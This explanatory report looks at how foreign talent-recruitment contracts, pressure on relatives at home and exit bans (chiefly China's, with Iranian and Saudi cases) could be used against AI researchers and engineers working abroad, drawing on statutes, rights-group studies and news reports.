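The second test concerns the sponsor, which must be a country of concern, an entity based in one, or an institution or program that the Defense Department has listed. The countries of concern are China, North Korea, Russia and Iran, and the Secretary of State can add more. Saudi Arabia is not one of them, so a secret contract with a university in Riyadh would fall outside the definition unless the Defense Department had listed the university or its program, even if an identical contract with a university in Moscow would meet it.

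Read literally, the definition might also cover the 2018 scholarship agreement, since ending it unilaterally is a serious breach. That would depend on whether a student who can pay to get out of it counts as unable to leave.

Normal academic activities such as conference talks, joint research with open exchange, sabbaticals and recommendation letters for students generally do not count as talent recruitment under the White House science office's February 2024 guidance, which the University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* reproduces. This exemption does not apply if an institution or program on the Defense Department's list funds, organises or manages the activity. The statute separately requires agencies to apply these rules without targeting people by race, ethnicity or national origin.

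Under the U.S. Code's *Malign foreign talent recruitment program prohibition*, each key researcher on a grant proposal must certify that she is not in such a program, and must certify it again every year while the award lasts. Her employer must certify that she knows the rule and has complied. NSF slides posted by COGR, an association of research universities, give mid-2025 as the start of yearly certification for lead researchers on awards made since 20 May 2024.

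A researcher who signs a false certificate can be held personally liable. *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* (2026), a review for research administrators, describes how recent legislation and guidance have shifted liability for nondisclosure towards individuals, and explains how fraud statutes and the False Claims Act apply. Institutions still pay too, and the counterintelligence centre's bulletin lists three universities that each paid between about $300,000 and $700,000 in 2024 over undisclosed foreign funding. NSF describes a case in which a researcher under subpoena produced only part of an application to a talent program, then resigned and left the country. NSF barred the researcher from receiving federal awards from any agency for a fixed term.

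US policy is shifting its focus from the agreements researchers sign to the people and institutions they work with. Congress has so far not passed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal grants to researchers with broadly defined "affiliations" with hostile foreign entities. Universities and the American Physical Society opposed it, and it was dropped from the defence bill for fiscal 2026, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. That year's defence act did extend limits on Defense Department funding for joint research with listed institutions, according to *Actions Taken Research Security*, a summary by the Association of American Universities. NSF then announced a similar policy for its own funds, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026).

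These rules apply only to federally funded research. An engineer paid from an AI company's own revenue makes no certification and could join Qiming without breaking them, though she would probably be breaking her employment contract and would commit a crime if she passed on trade secrets. If the company took a federal research award and named her as a key researcher, the ban would apply to her.

### Rules in other countries

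Canada's approach is the closest to America's. Since 2024 its federal granting agencies have refused to fund work in sensitive fields, including AI, if a researcher on the grant is currently affiliated with or funded by a listed institution in China, Iran or Russia, whatever the researcher's contract requires.

Denmark screens applicants for espionage risk. ScandAsia's *Danish universities reject Chinese researchers over espionage concerns* (2025) reported 24 rejections that year among applicants from China, Iran and Russia. Brian Vinter, a vice-dean at Aarhus University, said the information they would see could "put them under pressure to share it with a foreign power". The university therefore treats possible coercion as grounds for refusal, even if the applicant has signed no agreement with a foreign state.

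Peng reported that in 2023 the Netherlands was considering restrictions on council-funded students while preparing a security screening scheme.

### An AI engineer's contract, and when it becomes coercion

A hypothetical man prepares training data at the same San Francisco lab as the engineer with the worried father. Before joining the lab, he signed a five-year contract with a university AI institute in his home country. Its clauses are like those in NSF's Contract 4. He must work for the institute 60 days a year, and he receives 600,000 yuan annually plus a research fund of 2 million yuan, of which he has spent 500,000. The institute owns what he produces for it, and he may not reveal the contract or resign without consent.

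The researcher is in trouble with his employer from his first day. The sixty days he owes the institute far exceed his holiday allowance, so he works for it at night, and he has failed to declare this outside work. The lab's employment agreement almost certainly claims inventions related to his job, and the institute may claim the same inventions.

A recruit's progress report might summarise published papers in the first year. In the second year, the institute's director might ask how the recruit's lab filters its data. If the recruit answers, he has very likely stolen a trade secret for pay. He would count as a paid recruit, not a coerced one, because nobody has threatened him.

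If he refuses and resigns, he loses his salary and must return the unspent 1.5 million yuan, which may well still be in the university's accounts. To claim anything more, the institute would have to sue in China and then ask an American court to enforce the judgment, as a federal court in California did in 2009 with a Chinese money judgment over a helicopter crash. But California's law on foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties, and no American court would order him to hand over his employer's files. If he has no relatives or property in China and never visits, the resignation clause has very little force.

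The secrecy clause is much more dangerous. The director could reply that it would be a pity if the lab found out about the contract. That is a threat of harm, and from then on the engineer is being coerced. The director can make this threat because the engineer kept the contract secret, as he had promised, and it grows with every month he does so.

A scholarship works differently because the student has usually listed it on her CV, so there is nothing to expose. Suppose the first engineer had come to America on a council scholarship and stayed, with her aunt as a guarantor. If the council simply collects the debt, that is harsh but not coercion, because her aunt agreed to it. But the council *may* either demand payment or reduce it. An officer who warns that the council will collect unless the engineer talks is making a threat if the council normally leaves such debts uncollected. If it normally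 collects, his offer to cancel the debt is a bribe. Her aunt has no way of knowing whether she faces a threat or a bribe.

The engineer can end this pressure by repaying the debt, a remedy she doesn't have when a policeman visits her father at home. Her aunt would need seven years to earn the money, but a well-paid lab employee might earn it in a few months, and an employer could lend it to her. Repayment would not protect her family from other kinds of pressure.

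It is harder to judge whether bans encourage people to hide their contracts. They do create an incentive, since a professor who reports a prohibited contract must give it up or lose access to federal money, while one who conceals it keeps both until the contract is discovered. But concealment began long before the 2022 act. Lieber joined Thousand Talents in 2012 and Lewis in 2017, and the secrecy clause in Contract 4 dates from 2016. The recruiters, at least, clearly became more secretive under American pressure, with Beijing ceasing to advertise Thousand Talents while prosecutors were pursuing scientists under the Justice Department's China Initiative.

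The federal ban does not cover most staff at a private lab, so the lab can choose its own rule. If it dismisses anyone who admits to an old contract, the data engineer will keep quiet and the director can still threaten to expose him. He can tell his manager before the director does if the lab lets him declare the contract and end it without losing his job.

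## How do states put pressure on people abroad through relatives at home?

A state can press someone abroad by questioning, threatening or punishing relatives who live within its reach. Researchers have documented many such cases. Nearly all the targets were government critics or members of persecuted minorities, and the state usually wanted to silence them. Public cases in which a state used relatives to get technical knowledge out of a scientist or engineer are very rare, although senior US officials have warned about the practice for years.

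### How coercion by proxy works

Adamson and Tsourapas (2020), in *At Home and Abroad*, define coercion by proxy as the use or threat of sanctions, physical or otherwise, against someone inside a state's territory to repress someone outside it. They consider it a low-risk method for the state. The police act only in their own country, so they do not violate another state's sovereignty, and foreign governments and newspapers rarely notice.

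A state may punish someone abroad by targeting relatives at home. After the Omani blogger Mohammed al-Fazari defied a travel ban and sought asylum in Britain, Oman detained his brother for three weeks without charge. A state may also keep relatives at home to deter people abroad from disobeying it. North Korea sends mostly married men with children to work abroad, because a man with a family at home is less likely to defect.

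The purpose that matters most for a researcher is compellence, which means threatening relatives until the target does what the state demands. In November 2014, Chinese police made a man telephone his brother, a Uyghur factory worker in the Netherlands. They then took over the call and threatened to take the man away unless his brother informed on other Uyghurs in the Netherlands. Police could use the same kind of call to demand an AI lab's files, although that would not be repression in the usual sense.

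### What officials do to relatives

Pressure usually starts with officials visiting or calling relatives. In interviews for Amnesty International's *On My Campus, I Am Afraid* (2024), Chinese students abroad mainly described local police contacting their parents. One student, whom Amnesty calls Rowan, attended a commemoration of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown without giving her name or posting about it. Within hours, security officials found her father in China and told him to keep her away from such events.

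The visits can go on for months. Jiang Shengda, an artist who leads a group of Chinese activists in Paris, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that plainclothes police had repeatedly visited his parents in Beijing or made them come to teahouses and private restaurant rooms. His parents hid this from him until just before Xi Jinping's visit to France in 2024. During Xi's visit, Jiang's mother kept calling him while he waited to speak at a protest. He believed the police were making her call, so he did not answer, and he gave his speech.

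Some parents conceal the visits because officials tell them to, so a state's request can reach a researcher as an odd favour for a parent. The parents of another student in Amnesty's study asked him for a letter promising never to take part in politics in the United States again. He learned that police were involved when his father held up a note on a video call, warning him that someone was monitoring it. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, published an account by a Uyghur abroad who did not ask many questions when their father requested a residence permit, a student certificate and an address registration.

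Officials also threaten relatives' livelihoods. Amnesty's interviewees described threats to dismiss relatives, revoke their passports, or block their promotions, retirement benefits and access to education. Police who visited one student's parents had collected the ages and workplaces of about 20 relatives. They warned that his activities would affect the relatives' political background checks, which matter for government jobs and promotions. In Tajikistan, police told the father of a journalist in Europe that he would lose his schoolteaching job unless she came home.

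Amnesty could not confirm that Chinese authorities had carried out any of the threats its interviewees described, and none of the students had a relative in detention. But it cites press reports of other cases in which officials did act against relatives. In one, they froze the bank account of a dissident's parents after he attended a Tiananmen memorial in Australia.

Other governments have detained relatives. The Iranian journalist Masih Alinejad, who campaigns for women's rights from abroad, said the authorities had taken her father away nine times to denounce her to him, and that he no longer speaks to her. In 2021 Russian police charged the father of Ivan Zhdanov, who ran opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation from abroad, with abuse of office and arrested him. Zhdanov called it retaliation. In 2020 Saudi Arabia detained two adult children of Saad Aljabri, a former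 senior intelligence official living in Canada. A Saudi court later sentenced them to nine years and six and a half years in prison.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained an 84-slide presentation, dated 2013, from a Chinese county police bureau in Xinjiang. It taught domestic security officers 18 methods for controlling people they regarded as threats. One was the "emotional influence of kinship", which meant getting parents, children and wives to talk a person out of activism. Slides from one county cannot prove a national policy, but the methods closely match what people in many countries later described to ICIJ.

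### What the datasets and interviews can show

The best-known count of transnational repression, a database kept by the American rights group Freedom House, leaves out pressure on relatives. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) recorded 126 incidents in 2025, for a total of 1,375 since 2014 by at least 54 governments. China was the leading perpetrator in 2025, followed by Vietnam and Russia, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

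The database covers only direct, physical acts. Of the 126 incidents, 49 were detentions and 48 were unlawful deportations, and more than half took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa. Only ten occurred in the Americas, but experiences like Rowan's could still be common there, because the database would not count a policeman's visit to a father in China. Gorokhovskaia said in New Eurasia's *Escalating efforts* that there was "a whole universe" of digital or indirect repression besides these incidents.

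Most of the evidence on pressure through relatives comes from interviews. The main source on students, besides the Amnesty and ICIJ interviews, is Human Rights Watch's *They Don't Understand the Fear We Have* (2021), a study of Australian universities.

| Study | Whom the researchers interviewed | Cases of pressure on relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2020–21 | 24 pro-democracy students from mainland China and Hong Kong, 2 members of an embassy-linked student association and 22 academics, all in Australia | 3 verified |
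| Amnesty International, 2023 | 32 students and recent graduates from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, in eight countries | 10 |
| ICIJ, 2025 | 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted | About half |

These proportions do not show how common the practice is among Chinese people abroad. ICIJ's "half" is a share of dissidents whom China was already targeting. Human Rights Watch chose students with pro-democracy views and counted only cases it could verify, a number it called low. Amnesty relied more on students' own accounts and spoke to them after the 2022 protests against China's Covid controls had drawn many students abroad into activism. About 900,000 Chinese students were abroad when Amnesty wrote, and most had presumably done nothing to interest the police.

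The studies also miss people. Many students Human Rights Watch contacted were too frightened to talk, and Amnesty could not interview anyone from Tibet or Xinjiang. Most of ICIJ's interviewees had never reported the threats to the authorities where they lived, because they feared retaliation or doubted it would help. Someone who gave in and spied on friends has even more reason to stay silent, because speaking up might mean confessing to a crime.

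The interviews establish that the practice exists. ICIJ checked accounts against secret recordings of police interrogations and messages from security officers, and its reporters reviewed calls and texts between 11 officers in China and nine people abroad. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told ICIJ that allegations of transnational repression were "groundless".

Research on Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang, found much more widespread fear. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Your Family Will Suffer* surveyed 72 Uyghurs living in democracies, and 95.8 percent said they felt threatened. The survey was small and run by an advocacy group, and the figure covers every kind of threat, including online harassment. *We know you better than you know yourself* (Tobin and Elimä, 2023) described transnational repression in the Uyghur diaspora as universal.

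The largest study of countries other than China is *Going after the family* (Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy, 2022), which drew on 246 interviews about Middle Eastern diasporas. It examines how states abuse relatives at home to control dissidents abroad. Like the work on China, it is better evidence of how governments treat their opponents than of how they might treat an engineer who has never criticised them.

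### Demands to stop speaking or come home

Most documented demands are for silence. In Amnesty's research, all ten students whose families had been harassed by officials linked the harassment to their own activities abroad, such as protests, posters or talking to the media. Some targets gave in. The Vietnamese blogger Bui Thanh Hieu, exiled in Germany, quit blogging because officials were harassing his relatives at home, including his 86-year-old mother. Several members left Jiang's group in Paris after similar pressure on their families.

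There is also substantial evidence that states put pressure on relatives to make people return. China runs two campaigns to bring back fugitives, Fox Hunt and Sky Net. Safeguard Defenders found that China's main method was "persuading" people to return by putting pressure on their families and loved ones. China's state news agency said the authorities recovered 582 fugitives in the first half of 2023, a total that covers all methods. ICIJ examined the cases of nearly 50 people whom China had pursued through Interpol notices, and found that police had arrested some of their relatives to add pressure. In a Saudi case, Aljabri says Saudi Arabia is using his children to force him home.

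Some of the people China wants back are presumably guilty of fraud or corruption, and others are dissidents or business people. Researchers with useful skills rarely appear in this evidence, and China's talent programs offer them money and laboratories.

### Demands to inform on others

Demands to inform on others come closer to espionage, and the evidence about them mainly concerns Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed 11 Uyghur Australians, some of whom had recently visited relatives in Xinjiang. Police there interrogated one man more than a dozen times, once for over seven hours, seeking the addresses and phone numbers of prominent activists in Australia. When he said he did not have them, the police told him to watch the activists after he returned to Australia and photograph people at gatherings. They admitted that this would be difficult and look suspicious, but said he could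 try.

Police can make the same demand without waiting for a visit. A Uyghur man in Australia, whose children live with his parents in Xinjiang, said he refused when officials contacted him for information about others in the community. They told his family not to speak to him without permission, and came to the house to set up a call.

VOA, the US government broadcaster, reported a case that mixed threat and reward. Chinese police contacted Ablet, a Uyghur father in Turkey, and offered to let him see his imprisoned son on camera. They then promised to free the son and pay Ablet if he photographed Uyghurs in Turkey. He refused.

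Tobin and Elimä found that since 2017 the Chinese authorities have used more Uyghur informants, while backing off from people who resist. This suggests that police try many people and concentrate on those who give way. It might also mean that refusing is less dangerous than it seems, although nobody who is approached could rely on that. None of the studies can show how much useful information the police get, because informants rarely come forward.

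### Scientists and engineers

There is far less evidence that states use relatives to obtain technology. In 2019 Senator Mark Warner, then vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Chinese spy services were threatening the families of students in the United States who did not return with intellectual property. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, had also said Chinese students were compelled to steal research. Adamson and Tsourapas quote Warner's claim but give no case to support it. The claim deserves some weight because Warner had access to classified intelligence, but outsiders cannot check it.

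Some official accounts of technology theft do not mention families. In his opening statement at the June 2026 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, listed hacking, human intelligence, graft, academic partnerships and investment as methods of Chinese industrial espionage, but not threats to relatives.

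According to a ChinaFile essay, several Chinese scientists in the United States worried that Chinese intelligence officers could force them to hand over proprietary information and punish their families if they refused. They were also afraid that US investigators would suspect them of helping China. One established scientist had stopped visiting China to avoid "trouble from either side". The essay gives no example of an officer making such a demand.

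The clearest public case dates from 1939, when William Sebold, a German-born American who had worked in US aircraft plants, went to Germany to visit his mother. German intelligence officers questioned him about American military aircraft and told him to return to the United States as a spy. According to the FBI, he agreed because he feared reprisals against his relatives in Germany. But he went to the US consulate in Cologne and became a double agent for the FBI. By the end of 1941, the FBI had broken up a ring of 33 German spies, all of whom were convicted. One of them, Herman Lang, worked for the maker of the Norden bombsight, a secret aiming device for bombers, and had willingly given Germany details of it.

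In an Iranian case involving a scientist and his family, the alleged demand was that he return. Shahram Amiri, a nuclear scientist, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. In 2010 he went back to Iran, where he had left his wife and young son. American officials said he had defected and that Iran had threatened his family to get him back. Amiri said the CIA had kidnapped him. Iran hanged him in 2016. Most other Iranian scientists who say the state demanded their help were in detention during a visit home at the time, which is a different method from pressure through relatives.

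Some targets had technical backgrounds that did not interest the state. Wael Ghonim, an Egyptian activist in the United States, is a computer engineer who used to work for Google, but Egypt was worried about his politics. In 2019 Egypt's embassy in Washington asked him to "go silent or work with them", he said, and the authorities arrested his brother a few days after he refused. According to Introvigne's July 2026 summary, the latest study of Uyghur researchers abroad, by Adrian Zenz and Muetter Tohti, also concerns people targeted for other reasons, in this case for studying and campaigning on Uyghur issues, and how China silences them.

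Few public cases show a state trying to get technical secrets through a researcher's family, and in the strongest of them the attempt failed. But the human rights groups were looking for repression, not trade-secret theft. They found their subjects among activists, so an engineer coerced into stealing code would be unlikely to appear in their interviews.

### From silencing critics to extracting secrets

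Studies of critics are good evidence of how a coercion attempt begins. Chinese police, for example, traced an anonymous protester to her father within hours. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that both police and officers of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, had intimidated some targets and their families.

The comparison is much weaker for the later steps. A student who stops attending protests has done everything the police asked without breaking any law, and they can see that she has complied. An engineer ordered to copy training code must commit a serious crime in secret, and the officer giving the order cannot easily check what she sends. Because AI methods go out of date quickly, he will also want more in a few months, and every delivery is another chance for her to confess or for the lab to catch her.

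The Uyghur cases partly answer this objection. Police in Xinjiang asked people to perform secret tasks repeatedly, and they appear to have found enough willing or frightened informants to expand the practice. But photographing a community gathering is easier than taking code that a lab guards. Families in Xinjiang, where the state has detained people on a mass scale, also face a heavier threat than most engineers' families in Shanghai or Shenzhen would. A parent in those cities might lose a promotion or a passport, which is frightening but may not be enough to make their child risk years in an American prison.

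North Korea is a more worrying comparison. It sends programmers abroad to take remote jobs at Western companies under false names, and it presumably holds their families at home, as it does with its other overseas workers. This secret work can last for years. But the state selects and trains these programmers before they leave and supervises them closely afterwards. An engineer who has built her own life in San Francisco has a home, colleagues and a lawyer she can call, which make it easier to refuse or ask for help.

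Coercion might also have to succeed only once. After the engineer hands over a single file, the officer can threaten to expose her as well as to harm her father, and he no longer needs to visit her family at home. The best time to escape is therefore before the first delivery, as Sebold did by going to the consulate before he had handed anything over.

A coercing state could avoid many of these difficulties by asking for less. It could ask who works on the new model, who is unhappy, and who is planning a trip home, which would be the demand most like the documented ones. A researcher could answer in one conversation, and the answers could lead the state to someone with better access or someone willing to sell information. Police asked Uyghur visitors similar questions about who taught at weekend language schools in Australia and whose children attended. They told one visitor that helping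 would strengthen any future application to live in Xinjiang.

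## What can happen to a technology worker who travels home?

When a researcher visits her home state, officials can question her, take her phone or refuse to let her leave, without having to put pressure on her through her parents. Iran has imprisoned scientists who say they refused to work for its security services, and Russian officers tried to recruit a programmer who was in custody for 15 days. China's State Council Order No. 841, a regulation on exit and entry that took effect on 15 September 2026, widened the written grounds for barring citizens from leaving the country.

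### Exit bans under Order No. 841

Article 4 of the order gives officials three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving China. The table is based on the bilingual text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Police detained the person for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
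| Unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province after an embassy or similar body verifies the facts | Six months to three years from the return to China |
| Breaches of export-control, technology-transfer or similar rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No term stated |

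The ground of concern for the engineer in San Francisco is conduct abroad. The article mentions no court and does not specify whether Chinese or American law determines what is unlawful. If she refused the officer who visited her father and told her lab's security team about his call, the report may break the National Intelligence Law. An official could then treat it as an unlawful act abroad and keep her in China for up to three years. Nobody has publicly tested that reading. The term would start only when she returned, so time abroad would not count toward it.

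The export-control ground matters more to someone who worked at a Chinese company before moving abroad. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, interpret it as requiring an actual violation as well as a possible danger to industrial or technological security. They conclude that officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. But they tell companies to look closely at employees who join overseas competitors, and they ask whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could count as moving controlled technology across the border.

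In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft covers core technology, including weights and source code, for models that were trained on what regulators call "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. It exempts open-source technology and published research. Exporters already have to register such transfers before making them, including any that were under way when the ministry announced the draft on 16 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A researcher who left a Beijing lab for a Californian one last year, and still explains to new colleagues how the old lab trained its largest model, might fall under the final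 rules. This is far from certain, because the triggers for registration are mostly corporate transactions such as sales and licences.

Song and Guan's reading of Article 4 is fair, but it gives less protection than it seems to. Article 12(5) of the older Exit and Entry Administration Law already lets the authorities stop any citizen from leaving if their departure "may endanger national security or interests", even if they have violated nothing. *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (The National Law Review, 2026) points out that the government has not issued rules on when a breach endangers technological security. The ministry that alleges the violation therefore also judges how dangerous it is. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) notes that there is no time limit for this ground.

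Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it and how to appeal. The authority may withhold this notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". A ban for endangering national security will nearly always fit that exception, so people banned on this ground, who have the most at stake, are the least likely to be notified. Citizens cannot check whether they are under a ban. Most find out when they apply for documents or try to board a flight, according to a BBC report in Capital FM's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*.

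Chinese officials say the order is not aimed at ordinary travellers. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported on the day the order took effect that the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online discussion, wrote that the order targets people involved in illegal cross-border activities. Public reports have identified nobody barred under it. That is weak evidence either way, because the order has been in force for less than three months and the authorities may withhold notice.

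### Travel approval for AI staff in China

Separately from the order, Chinese agencies have begun requiring leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before any overseas trip, Bloomberg reported in May 2026. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the agencies choose people by how important they judge them to be to the country, and the list includes founders, researchers and executives. State companies and universities have long imposed such controls, but extending them to private firms was unusual.

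By September, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions. It is unclear how many people are on the list, or whether the family rule applies to everyone on it.

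On the lawyers' reading of Order No. 841, a person's job alone should not be a reason to keep them in China, yet it is the main reason under the approval system. Refusing permission for a trip is legally distinct from a formal exit ban, but an engineer whose application goes unanswered still stays in China.

The approval system does not apply to someone who works for an American lab, though it might affect her through her family. If her husband is a senior researcher at Alibaba, he may need permission to visit her, and an official could make that permission depend on her behaviour. If her father runs a chip company on the list, the rule might cover her as the child of a listed executive. Bloomberg's sources did not say whether officials apply it to children who already live abroad, so she could not be sure before flying home.

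### The Manus founders

The best-documented exit ban against people in AI involves two founders of Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. The company moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced it was buying the company for a reported $2 billion.

In March 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned Manus founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. The Financial Times first reported the story, which Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) summarises. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter.

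On 27 April the agency ordered the companies to undo the sale. In August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the travel ban, and that regulators had told Manus its business would not suffer once it had separated from Meta (reported in Chinese in Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*). Manus became independent again on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026). Xiao was in Singapore by 28 September, and on 8 October Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元* reported that the restrictions on both men had ended.

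Chinese officials have never explained the bans. They may have wanted to keep the founders available for an investigation, a common reason for exit bans in many countries. But the order of events suggests that they also used the bans to get the sale undone, which happened within about six months. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that Beijing's handling of Manus could guide how it regulates other Chinese AI companies.

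Nobody has reported that the officials asked Xiao or Ji for another company's secrets. Their case still matters to people who work abroad, because both men lived in Singapore and an invitation to a meeting was enough to bring them within the government's reach. The government imposed the ban six months before Order No. 841 took effect, so it did not need the new rules to do so. CISTEC, the Japanese trade-security body, thinks the order provides a clear legal basis for such bans.

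### Which rules reach whom

The people who could face these measures are staff of Chinese AI firms, Chinese citizens employed abroad, and foreign citizens (including former Chinese citizens).

| Rule | Staff of AI firms in China | Chinese citizens employed abroad | Foreign citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval before each trip | Some senior staff and some of their families | None reported | None reported |
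| Order No. 841, acts abroad | For what they do on trips | Once they return | Does not apply |
| Order No. 841, export-control and technology rules | Applies | Applies, mainly if they took technology out of China | Does not apply |
| Order No. 841, false statements by travellers | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Older exit-ban laws | Broad grounds | Broad grounds | Narrower grounds |
| Device inspection by state security | Applies | Applies | Applies |

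Commentators most often misread the order where it concerns foreign citizens. The provision that could hold a foreigner in China is Article 3, which lets immigration officers stop any traveller who gives false information from entering or leaving. Article 5 provides for refusing documents or entry to foreigners on Chinese sanctions lists, but Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), a critique of the order, interprets it as letting officials stop them from leaving.

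Older laws matter more for foreigners. Article 28 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets the authorities stop foreigners from leaving China if they are suspects or defendants in a criminal case, or if a court orders it over an unsettled civil dispute. CISTEC notes that Article 28 might also apply to foreigners who break Chinese export-control law. Under the Counterespionage Law, provincial state security offices can stop anyone they suspect of espionage from leaving, whatever their nationality.

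Song and Guan stress that former Chinese citizens do not retain Chinese nationality by keeping an old identity card or household registration. Keeping these documents can still cause trouble. A naturalized American who still travels on a Chinese passport gives border officers reason to treat her as Chinese, and the order's checks on electronic data make the mismatch easier to find.

### How often people are stopped from leaving

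No government publishes a full count of exit bans. In a 2023 report, Safeguard Defenders estimated that tens of thousands of Chinese citizens were under one at any time (Hong Kong Free Press, *China steps up use of exit bans under Xi Jinping*, 2023). The group later told the BBC that there were 89 records mentioning exit bans in the Chinese supreme court's database in 2016 and 188,760 in 2025.

That rise probably exaggerates the growth in exit bans, because a judgment can mention a ban without imposing one, and courts publish more of their decisions in some years than in others. The share of civil judgments that deal with exit bans is a better measure, and it rose from about 0.23 percent in 2019 to 7.3 percent in 2025. But civil judgments mostly concern private disputes, such as unpaid debts, so they are little help in understanding what state security officers do, since those officers do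 not need a court to keep someone in the country.

For foreigners, the usual source is a study by Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen, two American professors of business law. They sent freedom-of-information requests to six governments (the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands) and searched English and Chinese news reports, as they explain in *Exit Ban Risk When Doing Business in China*, on the blog of the law firm Harris Sliwoski. They found 128 cases between 1995 and 2019, of which 44 involved Canadians and 29 Americans. Harris Sliwoski reports that about a third arose from business disputes, and Carr and Wroldsen analysed those.

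This works out to about five known cases a year, a tiny fraction of the millions of foreigners who visited China annually. The true number must be higher, because this count leaves out people who never told their embassy or a journalist. The average risk for all visitors is also a poor guide to the risk for an engineer with access to an unreleased AI model, whom a state security office might single out.

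Two cases of China barring people from leaving the country became public in July 2025. One was Chenyue Mao, a Wells Fargo banker and US citizen born in Shanghai, who a foreign ministry spokesman said was involved in a criminal case. The other was a Chinese American employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office who had gone to visit family. The Washington Post reported that he had not disclosed his government job on his visa application. According to Human Rights Watch, the authorities had charged neither of them with a crime. There is no public evidence that officials tried to recruit either one, though such an attempt would be unlikely to appear in the news.

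Officials can also keep one person in the country to put pressure on another. In 2018 two American siblings, Cynthia Liu, a McKinsey consultant, and Victor Liu, a Georgetown student, flew to China to visit a sick grandfather. The authorities refused to let them leave because they wanted the siblings' father, a former bank executive accused of a $1.4 billion fraud, to return from abroad and surrender. He did not, and China let his children go in 2021. Neither sibling faced charges. More recently, Amnesty International objected to bans on activists' relatives as well as activists in *EU action needed to end China's exit bans targeting human rights defenders*.

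Saudi Arabia also uses exit bans. In November 2021 it arrested Saad Almadi, a retired project manager with Saudi and American citizenship who lived in Florida, while he was visiting Riyadh. A court imprisoned him over critical tweets. The government released him in March 2023 but barred him from leaving the country until late 2025.

### Ahmadreza Djalali and the Iranian scientists

The clearest accounts of officials demanding that a scientist spy and punishing him for refusing come from Iran. Ahmadreza Djalali, a specialist in disaster medicine, studied how hospitals cope with mass casualties, including those from chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. He lived in Stockholm with his wife and two children and had worked at the Karolinska Institute and at universities in Italy and Belgium. In April 2016 he flew to Iran at the invitation of universities there, and intelligence ministry officers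 arrested him.

Amnesty International, which has campaigned for him, says he spent seven months without access to a lawyer, three of them in solitary confinement. In October 2017 a revolutionary court in Tehran sentenced him to death for "corruption on earth". Prosecutors alleged that, in return for money and help with living in Sweden, he had given Israel's foreign intelligence service information about Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom had been assassinated.

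Djalali gave another explanation in a letter from prison. He wrote that in 2014, on an earlier visit, people from Iran's military and intelligence services had asked him to collect information in Europe, including on critical infrastructure and counterterrorism. He answered that he was a scientist and not a spy. In December 2017 Iranian state television broadcast what it presented as his confession. In a recording from prison, Djalali said that interrogators had written the words and made him read them, threatening to execute him and to harm his children in Sweden and his mother in Iran.

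Sweden granted him citizenship in 2018, which did not help him, because Iran does not recognise its citizens' other nationalities. Iran did not release him when the two countries exchanged prisoners in June 2024. He was still under sentence of death in 2025, more than nine years after his arrest.

Nobody outside the Iranian state can check what happened in 2014, and a man facing execution has a strong reason to give the most sympathetic account. But other Iranian scientists have told similar stories. Police arrested Omid Kokabee, a laser physicist studying for a doctorate at the University of Texas, at Tehran airport in early 2011 as he was leaving after a family visit. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison for communicating with a hostile government. Lasers can be used to enrich uranium, and Kokabee said in a letter reported by Nature in 2013 that officials had repeatedly pressed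 him to join military research and that he was in prison because he had refused. Iran released him on parole in 2016, after surgeons had removed a cancerous kidney. Hamid Babaei, a doctoral student in Belgium, was sentenced to six years in 2013. His supporters say this followed his refusal to inform on other Iranian students.

If Djalali's account is right, Iran did not punish him for refusing until a later visit. He was able to leave the country in 2014 and continue his work. A researcher who refused an approach on her last trip home and returned safely may therefore still be at risk on the next one. Iran also appears to have obtained no European secrets from him. Imprisoning him ended any chance of making him a source, although other Iranian scientists abroad will have noticed what happened to him.

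### Kirill Parubets and the returned phone

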